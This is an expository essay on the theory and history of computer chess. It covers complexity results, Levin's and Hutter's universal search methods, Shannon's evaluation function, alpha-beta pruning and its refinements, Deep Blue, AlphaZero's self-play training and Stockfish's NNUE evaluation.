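In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved a limit on solving a generalised version of chess, played on an n-by-n board without the fifty-move rule. Each side has one king, and the number of other pieces grows with the board. They showed that any method that always correctly decides whether White can force a win from a given position must, on some positions, take time that grows exponentially with some power of n.

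The ultimate reason is a timed version of the halting argument. The contrary program runs a given program on that program's own text, for a number of steps exponential in the length of the text, and then gives the opposite answer. No program that finishes within the limit can agree with the contrary program on every input, so some problems cannot be solved without taking exponential time. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein translated a problem of this kind into chess by designing positions in which the moves simulate a logic game that other researchers had already shown to require exponential time. A fast method for chess on large boards would also solve the logic game quickly, so no such method can exist.

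The theorem describes how the work grows as n increases, so it doesn't directly determine how hard chess is on the ordinary board, where n is always 8. A finite table, like Shannon's dictionary, could hold all the answers for that board. For the opening position alone, three programs could each print one fixed answer: "White can force a win", "Black can force a win" or "draw". One of them solves the problem correctly and almost instantly, but nobody knows for certain which one.

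An exponential function can also be small when n is small, and 2ⁿ is only 256 when n is 8. J. M. Robson proved in 1984 that checkers on an n-by-n board also requires exponential time, yet Schaeffer's team solved the 8-by-8 game in 2007. The chess theorem excludes a quick rule, like Bouton's for Nim, that works for every position on every size of board, but a quick rule for the 8-by-8 board alone could still exist.

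### When a fast method is too slow

Even a method with a polynomial running time may be too slow to use. When computer scientists compare methods, they usually describe how the running time grows and leave out constant factors, so 5n³ steps and a trillion times n³ steps are both written as O(n³). Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, warns that this can be severely misleading, since even 10⁴² counts as O(1), the same as a single step.

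Matrix multiplication is a standard example. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight. A program can cut a large matrix into four blocks, treat them as the entries of a 2-by-2 matrix, and use the same method again to multiply the blocks. Doubling the matrix's width n then multiplies the work by about seven instead of eight, so the number of steps grows as n²·⁸¹ instead of n³. Some software uses Strassen's method for large matrices, so Hutter overstated the problem when he wrote in 2002 that nobody used it in practice because its constant factor was too large.

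Around 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in a number of steps that grows roughly as n²·³⁸, but with an enormous constant factor. People call methods like this *galactic algorithms* because they would be faster only on problems too large for any computer on Earth. For example, suppose one method takes 2n³ steps and another takes 10¹² × n²·⁴ steps, where 10¹² is an invented figure. The second method is faster only when n is more than about 3 × 10¹⁹, and a matrix of that size has about 10³⁹ entries.

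### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a single method that is, apart from a constant factor, as fast as any possible program for a large class of problems. These are problems whose answers are quick to check once someone has found them. Factoring is one, since multiplying the proposed factors shows at once whether they are right. As Hutter explains it, Levin's search works like this:

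1. List all possible programs, written in binary.
2. Run them all side by side, and give a program that is l bits long a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time.
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it. Stop at the first correct one.

The fractions add up to no more than one, provided that no program in the list is the beginning of another. A computer with a single processor can switch between the programs. In a simple variant due to Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, it runs one step of a program at a time, taking the programs in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. Program 1 gets every second step, program 2 every fourth, and program k one in every 2ᵏ. Most of the programs produce nonsense, and many never stop. The halting problem means that no algorithm could identify all the endless ones in advance, but this doesn't matter, because the other programs keep getting their turns.

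Suppose that some program of length l solves the problem in T steps, including the time to check the answer. It gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computing time, so Levin's search finishes within

2ˡ × T steps.

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including programs nobody has written. If there is a polynomial-time program for factoring, Levin's search already factors numbers in polynomial time, even though nobody knows that program. The multiplier 2ˡ depends on the length of the program, not on the number to be factored, so O notation omits it.

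The multiplier in Levin's search remains part of the running time. For a program of 10 bits it is 1,024, and for 100 bits it is about 10³⁰. A program of 1,000 bits is only 125 characters long, much too short for the number field sieve, but its multiplier is already about 10³⁰¹. For RSA-250, Levin's search would probably find the answer sooner through a short trial division program than through the number field sieve. If that short program took 200 bits, the upper bound on the search time would be about 10⁶⁰ times the running time of trial division, which would already take far too long on its own.

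Levin's search looks for programs by brute force, so each extra bit in the program it needs can double the work. It can still be useful if a very short program solves the problem, and Hutter cites successful applications by researchers who used it carefully. It does not help with perfect chess, regardless of the program's length, because there is no known quick way to check that a move is perfect.

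### Searching for proofs

Marcus Hutter, who also devised an idealised reasoner called AIXI, found a way to avoid both the need for a quick check and the multiplier 2ˡ on the main running time. His algorithm starts from a program that is correct but may be very slow, such as full minimax for chess, and searches for a faster program that provably gives the same answers. It divides the computer's time between three processes:

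- One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible proofs in a formal system of logic. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the same answer as the original and finishes within a stated time limit.
- Another 10% goes to calculating these time limits for the input at hand, to see which of the programs found so far has the lowest.
- The remaining 80% goes to running the best program found so far, first for one step, then from the beginning for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes. This process begins with the original program.

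Let p be any program that provably gives the right answers, and let t(x) be a proven limit on its running time for the input x. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to calculate t(x)) + c steps,

where d and c depend on p but not on x. The 5 comes from the doubling. Once the algorithm has found p, the first run long enough for p to finish takes at most 2t(x) steps, and all the shorter runs before it take at most another 2t(x). The total is 4t(x), and since this process gets 80% of the computer's time, the whole algorithm takes 4t(x) / 0.8 = 5t(x).

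For large enough inputs, the algorithm is therefore usually at most about five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct. If a matrix multiplication method that takes about n² log n steps exists, along with a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm already matches it apart from the factor of five and the added terms. (For some problems there is no fastest program at all, because every program can be improved on. Hutter avoids this difficulty by ignoring programs that have no proof of correctness.)

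The problem is the size of c, the time it may take to find the proof. Hutter estimates that c is proportional to 2ⁿ × n², where n is the proof's length in bits. If a shortcut to perfect chess existed and its correctness proof were only 1,000 bits long, the upper limit on the time needed to find that proof would be more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. The algorithm could therefore complete the full minimax search of Shannon's 10¹²⁰ variations long before it found the shortcut.

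In matrix multiplication, the constant c matters less as the matrices get larger, because the rest of the work grows and c does not. Chess is always played on an 8-by-8 board, so the problem never grows large enough for the guarantee to become useful. Hutter acknowledges that his bounds for the constants are "tremendous" and that the theorem does not help with poorly specified problems. If a programmer cannot say what makes a move good, there is no specification that a faster program could be proved equivalent to.

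## The search methods that made chess programs strong

General methods like Hutter's are no use to a machine that has three minutes to choose a chess move. Shannon envisioned a machine that would search part of the game tree, stop long before the end of the game, and estimate which side was better in each position where it stopped, an outline that chess programs still follow. In the fifty years after his proposal, programmers found many ways to leave out parts of the tree. Some provably give the same answer as a full search to the same depth, while others only usually do.

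### A formula for judging positions

An *evaluation function* estimates how good a position is without playing it out. Shannon illustrated the idea with a simple formula that gives each side points for what it has on the board:

| Feature | Points for each |
|---|---|
| King | 200 |
| Queen | 9 |
| Rook | 5 |
| Bishop or knight | 3 |
| Pawn | 1 |
| Doubled, backward or isolated pawn | −0.5 |
| Legal move available | 0.1 |

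Shannon's formula subtracts Black's point total from White's, so a positive result favours White. It deducts half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn, because these pawns block each other or lack the protection of other pawns. A king counts for more than everything else combined, so no other gain can outweigh checkmate. Shannon also listed terms that a fuller formula might include, such as rooks on open files and attacks on the squares around a king.

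Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop and an extra pawn, which gives 5 − 3 − 1 = +1. White also has one more isolated pawn than Black (−0.5), and 28 legal moves to Black's 34 (−0.6). The total is −0.1, so the formula puts Black slightly ahead despite having less material.

Shannon said that the principles behind such formulas have only "a kind of statistical validity", and that each probably has a counterexample. The formula is therefore a heuristic. An exact function would need just three values, for a win, a draw and a loss, and a program with one would never need to look more than one ply ahead. A heuristic function needs a wider range of values because a player who may go wrong later is better off a queen ahead than a pawn ahead, even if perfect play would win both positions.

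### Every line or selected lines

The simplest way to use the formula is what Shannon called a *type A* strategy. The machine searches every line of play to the same depth, applies the formula to the final positions, and works back by minimax. He calculated that looking three moves ahead for each side, or six plies, would produce about 10⁹ positions. At one per microsecond, the machine would need more than 16 minutes for each move and over ten hours for its half of a 40-move game. (He was rounding up from 729 million.)

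Such a machine would also play badly, because it stops at six plies whatever is happening on the board. If the last move of a line is a queen capture by Black, the formula counts Black as a queen ahead, even if White can recapture on the next move. Shannon thought the formula was meaningless in the middle of an exchange and should be applied only to "quiescent" positions, where no exchange is under way.

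He preferred a *type B* strategy, which adds two rules. The first tests whether a position is quiet. A position isn't quiet if, for example, a less valuable piece is attacking a more valuable one. The machine would follow each line for at least two moves and then continue until it reached a quiet position, up to a limit of perhaps ten moves. The second rule selects the moves worth examining. Checks, captures and attacking moves get high scores, defensive moves get medium ones, and the minimum score rises as the machine looks further ahead.

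Examining only the moves that look promising is closer to how people play. De Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud while they chose a move, and in one experiment the master considered only 16 variations and 44 positions. Shannon saw a danger in choosing moves by their appearance, though. A move that lets the opponent take a piece looks bad at first, but it is often very strong because taking the piece would be a mistake.

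### Skipping moves that cannot matter

*Alpha-beta pruning* skips branches that cannot change the minimax answer. Shannon illustrated minimax with a tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The lowest values Black can reach after each of White's moves are +1, −7 and −6. The table below uses these three values, but the other numbers are invented. The program works through the table row by row, from left to right.

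| White's move | Reply a | Reply b | Reply c | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | +1 | +4 | +2 | +1 |
| Move 2 | −7 | +3 (skipped) | 0 (skipped) | −7 |
| Move 3 | −6 | +5 (skipped) | −2 (skipped) | −6 |

- The program examines all three replies to move 1. Black would choose reply a, so move 1 is worth +1 to White.
- Reply a to move 2 gives −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or less after this move, and White can already get +1 by playing move 1. The other two replies could only make move 2 worse for White, so the program skips them.
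- Reply a to move 3 gives −6, which rules out move 3 for the same reason.

The program has examined five of the nine final positions and found the same move and value as full minimax. It has not found the exact values of moves 2 and 3, since a skipped reply might have been even better for Black, but it doesn't need them to choose the best move.

The saving depends on the order of the moves. If the program tries move 2 first, then move 3 and then move 1, it examines all nine positions. It has no earlier move to compare with move 2, so it examines all three replies. It can stop early on move 3 only if some reply is worth −7 or less to White, and on move 1 only if some reply is worth −6 or less, but neither move has such a reply.

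In deeper trees, the program keeps track of two bounds. Alpha is the score White can already guarantee with other moves, and beta is the score Black can already hold White to. The program abandons a position once it proves that the position's value lies outside these bounds, because one of the players would avoid that position.

Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, gives the best possible case, which Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore had proved in 1975. If every position has b moves, the search is d plies deep, and the best move always comes first, alpha-beta examines

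b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions. The brackets mean d/2 rounded up and d/2 rounded down. The two main terms correspond to two proofs:

- To show that White can get at least a certain value, the program needs one good move at each of White's turns, but has to consider every reply by Black. If White moves first, this takes b^⌊d/2⌋ final positions.
- To show that White can get no more than that value, it needs one good reply at each of Black's turns, but has to consider every move by White. This takes b^⌈d/2⌉.

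The formula subtracts one because both proofs include the final position of the line in which both sides play their best moves. In the three-by-three tree, the three replies to move 1 show that White can get at least +1, and reply a to each of the three moves shows that White can get no more than that.

For 30 moves in each position, the numbers are:

| Plies | All final positions | Best case for alpha-beta | Time for the best case at a million a second |
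|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 | 0.002 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 53,999 | 0.05 seconds |
| 8 | 656 billion | 1.6 million | 1.6 seconds |
| 12 | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 billion | 24 minutes |
| 80 | 1.5 × 10¹¹⁸ | 2.4 × 10⁵⁹ | 7.7 × 10⁴⁵ years |

With alpha-beta, a program searching six plies can get the same answer by examining 53,999 positions instead of 729 million. The method roughly halves the exponent, so a program can search about twice as deep in the same time. But the work still grows exponentially with depth, so perfect chess by this method is still impossible in practice, as it was for Shannon.

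Several people discovered the idea independently. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, suggested it in the mid-1950s. He later said, in a remark quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki entry *Alpha Beta*, that Turing, Shannon and other early chess programmers had not noticed it. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon described pruning in a 1958 paper on their chess program. According to Marsland, the first thorough treatment seems to be a 1963 paper by Alexander Brudno in the Soviet Union. Some early versions missed some chances to prune because they kept only one of the two bounds, and Knuth and Moore corrected this flaw.

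The idea took surprisingly long to develop, considering that chess players use it all the time. Hsu (1999), who designed the chips for Deep Blue, points out that a player who sees that a move loses the queen doesn't study the opponent's other replies.

### Getting close to the best case

Alpha-beta works best when good moves are searched first, but a program can't be sure which moves are good before it searches. Programmers therefore looked for quick ways to guess, a technique called *move ordering*. Many programs try captures first, starting with the most valuable piece they can take, because a capture often refutes a bad move. With the *killer heuristic*, a program gives priority to moves that have just refuted other lines at the same depth. If Black is threatening checkmate with the queen, for instance, the same queen move refutes nearly every White move that ignores the threat. Jonathan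 Schaeffer, who later led the work on checkers, proposed the *history heuristic* in 1983. It counts how often each move has worked anywhere in the tree, so that the program can try the most successful ones first. A wrong guess slows the search but doesn't change the minimax value.

Chess programs also have to move within a time limit, and the time a search will take is hard to predict. A six-ply search may take ten seconds in one position and ten minutes in another, and a program that runs out of time halfway through may not yet have looked at the best move. With *iterative deepening*, the program searches to one ply, then starts again and searches to two, then three, and so on. When time runs out, it can play the best move from the last search it completed. The earlier searches are small compared with the last one, and Marsland measured an average overhead of only about 5%. The first programmers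 to try iterative deepening were surprised to find that it often took less time than searching straight to the final depth. It can be faster because the program can store the best moves from each search and try them first in the next one, which lets alpha-beta skip more moves.

*Transposition tables* reduce repeated work when different orders of moves lead to the same position. The program stores each position it has searched, together with the best move, the score, the depth of the search, and whether the score is exact or only a bound. If the position comes up again and the stored search was deep enough, the program does not need to repeat it. If the stored search was too shallow, the program still has a good move to try first. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, notes that the MIT program Mac Hack already had a table of this kind in the 1960s.

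To find a stored position quickly, most programs use a method that Albert Zobrist published in 1970. It assigns a random binary number to every combination of a piece and a square, 12 × 64 = 768 in all, plus a few for castling and *en passant*. The program calculates a position's index by combining the numbers for all its pieces with XOR, an operation that gives a 1 in each binary place where an odd number of them have a 1, and a 0 elsewhere. Combining a number with itself cancels it out, so when a piece moves, the program only has to combine the old index with the numbers for the piece's old and new squares.

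The table preserves the minimax answer with some small exceptions. Two positions can occasionally have the same index. A stored score may come from a deeper search than the current one requires, which is usually an advantage but isn't what a fixed-depth search would have found. A score that was correct when stored may be wrong later if the game is close to a draw by repetition or the fifty-move rule.

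*Minimal-window search* also saves work without changing the result. Proving that a move is worse than the best one so far takes less computation than finding out how much worse it is. The program therefore finds a proper score for the first move, then tests only whether each of the others beats it. If one does, the program may have to search that move again to get its score.

Marsland compared these methods on a standard set of chess positions, using a simple program that searched up to eight plies. Together, minimal windows, memory tables and the history heuristic came close to Knuth and Moore's best case at odd depths. So by the mid-1980s, large further savings at the same depth could come only from recognising more repeated positions or from giving up the guarantee.

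### Searching until the position is quiet

Programs use a *quiescence search* to avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange, a problem that none of these methods solves. It carries out Shannon's idea of evaluating only quiet positions. In its simplest form, when the program reaches its depth limit, the side to move can either accept the current evaluation or make a capture. After a capture, the opponent has the same choice, and this continues until one side accepts the evaluation or runs out of captures. More elaborate versions also include checks.

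According to Hsu, an early measurement found that a program with quiescence search played as well as one that searched four plies deeper without it. Quiescence search ignores most of the legal moves, so it usually multiplies the number of positions by only two to four, whereas another four plies can multiply it by as much as a thousand.

But a search that includes only captures can miss a quiet move that attacks two pieces at once or threatens checkmate. It is also prone to the *horizon effect*, in which delaying moves push an unavoidable loss beyond the depth limit. Marsland gives an example in which Black cannot save the queen but can keep blocking a bishop's attack on it by advancing pawns, each of which the bishop takes. An eight-ply search can end after Black has lost the fourth pawn but before the queen is taken. The program then scores the line as losing four pawns to save the queen,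 although Black will lose the queen too.

### Why selective programs lost ground

Most chess programs before 1973 were type B because selecting moves greatly reduces the work. A program that keeps only seven moves in each position examines 7⁴ = 2,401 lines at four plies instead of 810,000. These programs varied in strength. In 1951, Turing worked by hand through one that examined only lines with captures. According to UC Irvine's *A brief history of computer game programs* (1997), it played aimlessly and lost to a weak player. A later type B program for the IBM 704 took eight minutes to search four plies and played like a passable amateur.

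David Slate and Larry Atkin's chess program at Northwestern University won the first three North American computer championships, from 1970 to 1972. It searched selectively, using a crude evaluation function to pick the most promising moves in each position and ignoring the rest. Slate and Atkin thought that its success was mostly luck and that its weaknesses would soon show. In 1973 they rewrote it from scratch as Chess 4.0 and, in their words, "dumped selective searching in favor of full-width searching", which considers every legal move (quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*). Chess 4.0 won the 1973 championship after only a few months of work, and its successor Chess 4.6 won the world computer championship in 1977.

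Slate and Atkin objected to selection mainly because it might drop a key move near the start of a line, an error that searching elsewhere could not correct. The risk grows as lines get longer. If a program's rule keeps the right move 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will drop at least one move in a six-ply line about a quarter of the time.

Full-width search would still have been impractical without alpha-beta. According to the UC Irvine notes, Chess 4.5 examined 270 to 600 positions a second. At 600, a full six-ply search would take two weeks, but alpha-beta would take 90 seconds in the best case. Alpha-beta is why type A programs could succeed on machines far slower than the one Shannon had imagined.

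Other programmers also adopted full-width search. At Bell Laboratories, Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built Belle, which had special circuits for chess. At the 1980 world computer championship, Belle tied with Chaos, one of the few remaining selective programs, and then won the playoff convincingly. Marsland called this perhaps the best evidence yet that deeper search more than made up for an apparent lack of chess knowledge. Blitz was also selective at first, but the time this saved was often not worth the risk. Its programmers switched to full-width search when they got access to a Cray supercomputer, and the program won the 1983 world championship as Cray Blitz.

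None of these results is conclusive on its own. Chess 4.0 differed from its predecessor in much more than its search, Belle had special hardware, and Cray Blitz changed its method and its computer at about the same time. Some results also favored selective search, such as Chaos's win over Chess 4.0 at the 1974 world championship. The better evidence is that several teams who had worked hard on selective programs stopped selecting moves by appearance and did better afterwards. Most of them kept quiescence search, which Shannon had proposed as part of the same selective strategy.

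### Deep Blue

Hsu began by asking what would happen if someone made a machine like Belle a thousand times faster. His group at Carnegie Mellon University built Deep Thought, which in 1988 became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament game. He and some colleagues then moved to IBM, where they built Deep Blue. In its first match against Garry Kasparov, in 1996, Deep Blue was level after four games. Kasparov had found its weaknesses by then and won the last two, which led Hsu to conclude that speed alone was not enough.

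The 1997 machine had 30 IBM processors and 480 chess chips. Each chip could generate moves, evaluate positions and carry out a search on its own, and examined 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The whole machine sustained about 200 million. For a 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies and passed the resulting positions to all 30, which searched four plies more. The chips then searched the last four plies and ran the quiescence search beyond them. The ordinary processors handled less than 1% of the positions but controlled two-thirds of the depth, so their programs could be complicated without slowing the machine down much. These programs followed forcing lines, in which the opponent has few sensible replies, up to 40 plies deep.

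At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue could search 36 billion positions in a three-minute move. Without pruning, that would have been enough for only seven plies, assuming 30 legal moves per position (30⁷ is about 22 billion). Deep Blue could search much deeper because its chips had a built-in minimal-window search, a form of alpha-beta.

Hsu's team could have made the machine two to four times faster through software changes, but worked on improving the chess knowledge in its evaluation instead. If a king had not yet castled, for example, the chips estimated how safe it would be after castling on either side and if it stayed in the centre. They combined the three estimates according to how easy castling was and how safe each place would be. Since the full evaluation took 11 clock cycles, each chip first made a rough estimate in a single cycle and worked out the rest only when it might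 matter, which was about 15% of the time at realistic search depths. The team could change the weight of each feature in software, and did so between games of the match.

Deep Blue won by 3.5 to 2.5. Hsu warned against reading much into the rating this implied, because six games are a small sample. A test during development gives some idea of how much the chess knowledge helped. A hardware fault had slowed a single chip to roughly the speed of the best commercial program on a personal computer, but the chip still won all ten games against two such programs, so its advantage can't have come from examining more positions. However, Hsu noticed that the chips kept winning by exploiting the same few weaknesses in the commercial programs, so the scores probably overstate how much stronger the chips were in general.

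Deep Blue was more selective than the common description of it as pure brute force suggests. The 1997 chips had circuits for discarding irrelevant moves in the last few plies before the quiescence search, and the search extensions followed some lines to more than three times the normal depth. In IEEE Spectrum's *How Computer Chess Changed Programming*, Hsu credits brute force with winning the match but says "there are a lot of selective elements in there".

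### How selection came back

In 1986 Marsland advised programmers to avoid most methods of *forward pruning*, which drop moves without proof that they are irrelevant. But he saw every reason to look for better ones, since they could let a search examine fewer positions than the minimum alpha-beta requires. Two forward-pruning methods that later became standard test a move with a shallow search before giving up on it.

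*Null-move pruning*, which spread widely in the 1990s, saves work on positions that are so good for one side that the opponent would have avoided them. If it is White's turn in such a position, the program lets White pass and searches Black's replies less deeply than usual, often by two or three plies. If White's score is still at least beta even though Black has had two moves in a row, the program assumes that some real move would do at least as well and skips the full search. Even with perfect move ordering, searching two plies less deeply takes only about a thirtieth of the work.

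The method relies on the assumption that having to move is never a disadvantage. This fails in *zugzwang*, where a player would be better off passing than making any legal move. Zugzwang occurs mostly in endgames, so many programs turn the method off when the side to move has only a king and pawns.

*Late move reductions* became common in the 2000s and depend on good move ordering. If the program tries the most promising moves first, the 20th move is unlikely to be the best, so the program searches later moves less deeply. If one of them does better than the best move so far, the program searches it again to the full depth. However, the shallow search can reject a strong move whose value only becomes visible at full depth.

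Reducing a move's search depth is less risky than discarding the move permanently because of how it looks, as selective programs often did before 1973. A reduced move still gets searched, and with iterative deepening it gets searched more deeply on each new pass. The program may therefore find a sacrifice at 12 plies that it missed at 10, while a program that keeps only the seven best-looking moves may never find it, however long it runs.

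The Chessprogramming wiki page *Claude Shannon* describes most current programs as closer to type A, with some characteristics of type B. They begin with every legal move, as in type A, but spend much more time on some moves than on others, as Shannon wanted type B to do.

### How much of this was in Shannon's paper

Hsu wrote in 1999 that chess programs still followed Shannon's basic design and that they were all "clones of Chess 4.5" in one way or another. Both descriptions are fair. Shannon's 1950 paper describes limited search, an evaluation function and the evaluation of quiet positions only. It also describes becoming more selective as a line gets longer, an idea that late move reductions apply in a safer form. Shannon suggested storing a few hundred standard openings for the machine to play from memory, as chess programs later did. He also imagined a computer with a "chess organ" in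 place of its arithmetic unit, which would have been much faster but, he thought, too expensive. Belle and Deep Blue were machines of roughly this kind.

He did not have iterative deepening, transposition tables or null-move pruning. His dictionary of positions stored moves for the whole game in advance, whereas a transposition table stores what the program has found during a search. His proof that White can at least draw if passing is legal is unrelated to null-move pruning, which uses a pass to save time.

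Shannon's most important omission was alpha-beta pruning, though he came very close to it. In his outline of a type A program, the machine works through Black's replies to one White move, stores the resulting value, and goes on to the next White move. That stored value is all it needs to prune the replies to the second move, but Shannon used it only to compare the two moves at the end. He never added an instruction to stop examining replies as soon as one of them made the second move worse than the first.

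Shannon's main evidence that type A would be too slow was his estimate that a six-ply search would take more than 16 minutes. Alpha-beta, which adds one comparison to the search procedure, reduces that to about a twentieth of a second in the best case on the same imaginary machine. His preference for type B was reasonable given what he knew, but it rested partly on the running time of a slower algorithm. He was right that a type A machine also needed a way to avoid stopping in the middle of an exchange, and full-width programs adopted one.

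Shannon thought the chief weakness of his design was that the machine would not learn from its mistakes. He suggested a higher-level program that would vary the terms and weights in the evaluation function and keep the values that won the most games, but he thought none of the methods proposed by then was practical. Nearly fifty years later, Deep Blue's designers still chose the features in its evaluation function themselves and built them into the chips.

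## Learned evaluation in place of written rules

Twenty years after Deep Blue's victory, the strongest chess programs still judged positions by features that people had chosen. Programmers had often tried Shannon's idea of a machine that improves its own evaluation function, with mixed results. In 1995 Sebastian Thrun's NeuroChess learned to predict the results of games, but it won only 13% of its games against a conventional program, GnuChess. Two later programs, KnightCap and Giraffe, reached the level of human masters. All three used a *neural network*, a formula with many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts.

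These programs put their networks into an ordinary alpha-beta search. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues note that such programs could not compete with those using faster, hand-written evaluation functions. They then describe AlphaZero, which Google's AI company DeepMind had adapted from an earlier program for the board game Go. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from random moves, and replaced both the hand-written evaluation and the alpha-beta search.

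### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero's training repeats four steps:

1. The network takes a position as input and produces a probability for each move and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates the result for the side to move. At first the weights are random, so these numbers mean nothing.
2. Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*. It goes down the tree from the current position 800 times. Each time, it stops at the first position it has not yet evaluated, gets the network's value for that position, and includes it in a running average for every move on the way there.
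3. The program plays both sides of a game this way. It picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search tried them, so it sometimes tries moves it would not otherwise play. At the end, the rules give the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's values closer to the results of the games, and its move probabilities closer to the shares of attention that the search gave each move. The next games use the new weights.

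In the second step, the program needs a rule for choosing which branch to follow. At each position, it takes the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. Move A has an average value of 0.10, a probability of 0.6 and 80 tries, so it scores about 0.17. Move B has an average of only 0.05 and a probability of 0.3, but the search has tried it just 15 times, so it scores about 0.24. The search tries B next. If B keeps turning out worse than A, its average falls and the search goes back to A.

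The fourth step reduces a measure of error,

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty for large weights. Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted. The sum runs over the legal moves, with π for the search's share of visits to each move and p for the network's probability. If the network predicted +0.2 and the player lost, the first term is (−1.2)² = 1.44, and training lowers the prediction for positions like that one. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% but the search spent 500 of its 800 visits on it, training raises the probability towards 62.5%.

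The search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone, because it looks ahead. Training the network to imitate the search therefore improves the network, which in turn improves the next search. This depends on the results of finished games, which come from the rules, not the network's guesses. Positions just before checkmate are the easiest to learn from. Once the network values them correctly, the search can use those values when it starts from positions that lead to them. Knowledge tends to spread backwards from the end of the game, roughly as in endgame tables, but without a guarantee that it is correct.

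AlphaZero also averages the values of the positions it searches after a move, instead of taking the best and worst of them as minimax does. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits a network whose estimates contain errors. In minimax, one badly overestimated position can determine the choice of move, while an average over many positions tends to cancel errors out.

In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, and after four hours it was already stronger than Stockfish, a leading conventional program. 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, played these games in parallel, so the first four hours were equivalent to more than two years on one chip.

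### The matches with Stockfish

DeepMind published results from two main matches. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs in both of them.

| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Time allowed | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 cores |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Stockfish's positions per second | 70 million | 60 million |
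| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.45% |

Chess players and programmers complained about the conditions of the first match. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, said in a comment printed by Doggers in *AlphaZero Chess* that the fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from using its methods for deciding when to take extra time. He said the version was a year old, ran on more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory for its transposition table. He thought there would have been many more draws under normal conditions. He also called AlphaZero's four hours of learning "highly misleading" because of the hardware used. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero was effectively using a supercomputer while Stockfish was running on something like his laptop.

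The second match dealt with most of Romstad's complaints. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, gave Stockfish the same number of processor cores as in the computer championship it had won in 2016, and let it manage its own time. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, considered the evidence of AlphaZero's superiority conclusive. But Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points in the first match and about 52 in the second, so the original conditions probably exaggerated its advantage. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

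Nakamura's complaint is harder to settle because there is no neutral machine for a match. Stockfish can't run on TPUs, and AlphaZero's network would be very slow on ordinary processors. AlphaZero did win with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, while searching about a ten-thousandth as many positions, so it would probably have won on much weaker hardware too. But evaluating one position with a deep network takes far more arithmetic than Stockfish's formula did, so searching a thousand times fewer positions doesn't mean using a thousand times less computation.

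AlphaZero's play also suggested that its evaluation was different in kind from adding up points for pieces. DeepMind reported in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) that the program seemed to value material less than other engines did, and would give up pieces early for advantages that came much later. Shannon's formula would count many of those sacrifices simply as losses.

### A network fast enough for alpha-beta

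A network like AlphaZero's is too slow for a conventional program, which evaluates tens of millions of positions a second. Most of the strongest programs for shogi, or Japanese chess, used linear evaluation functions, which add up a fixed number of points for each feature, as Shannon's does. These functions are fast, but they can't represent how the value of one feature depends on the others unless a programmer adds a separate feature for the combination. Yu Nasu's *EUNN* (2018) proposed a neural network that could represent such combinations and ran about as fast on an ordinary processor. Programmers call it NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network" with the initials reversed.

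The network saves computation by not recalculating what a move has not changed. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) describes the version that Stockfish first used. Its 41,024 inputs are mostly combinations of a king's square with another piece and that piece's square. An input is 1 if the combination is on the board and 0 otherwise, so at most 30 can be 1 at once. Each input has its own column of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are 1.

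If a knight moves from f3 to e5, only two inputs change. The program subtracts the column for a knight on f3 from a stored total and adds the column for a knight on e5, which takes 512 additions and subtractions. Multiplying every input by every weight would take more than ten million steps. The program keeps one such total for each king and recalculates it in full when that king moves. Zobrist's method of updating a position's index works on the same principle. The layers after the first are small enough to calculate in full each time.

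Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* announced the engine's neural network evaluation in August 2020. The network had learned from millions of positions evaluated by moderately deep searches. The new evaluation gained about 93 Elo points over the hand-written one in 60,000 fast games, and about 89 in 40,000 games on eight threads. According to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the network halved Stockfish's speed to about 50 million positions a second. The engine still played better because its evaluation of each position was more accurate.

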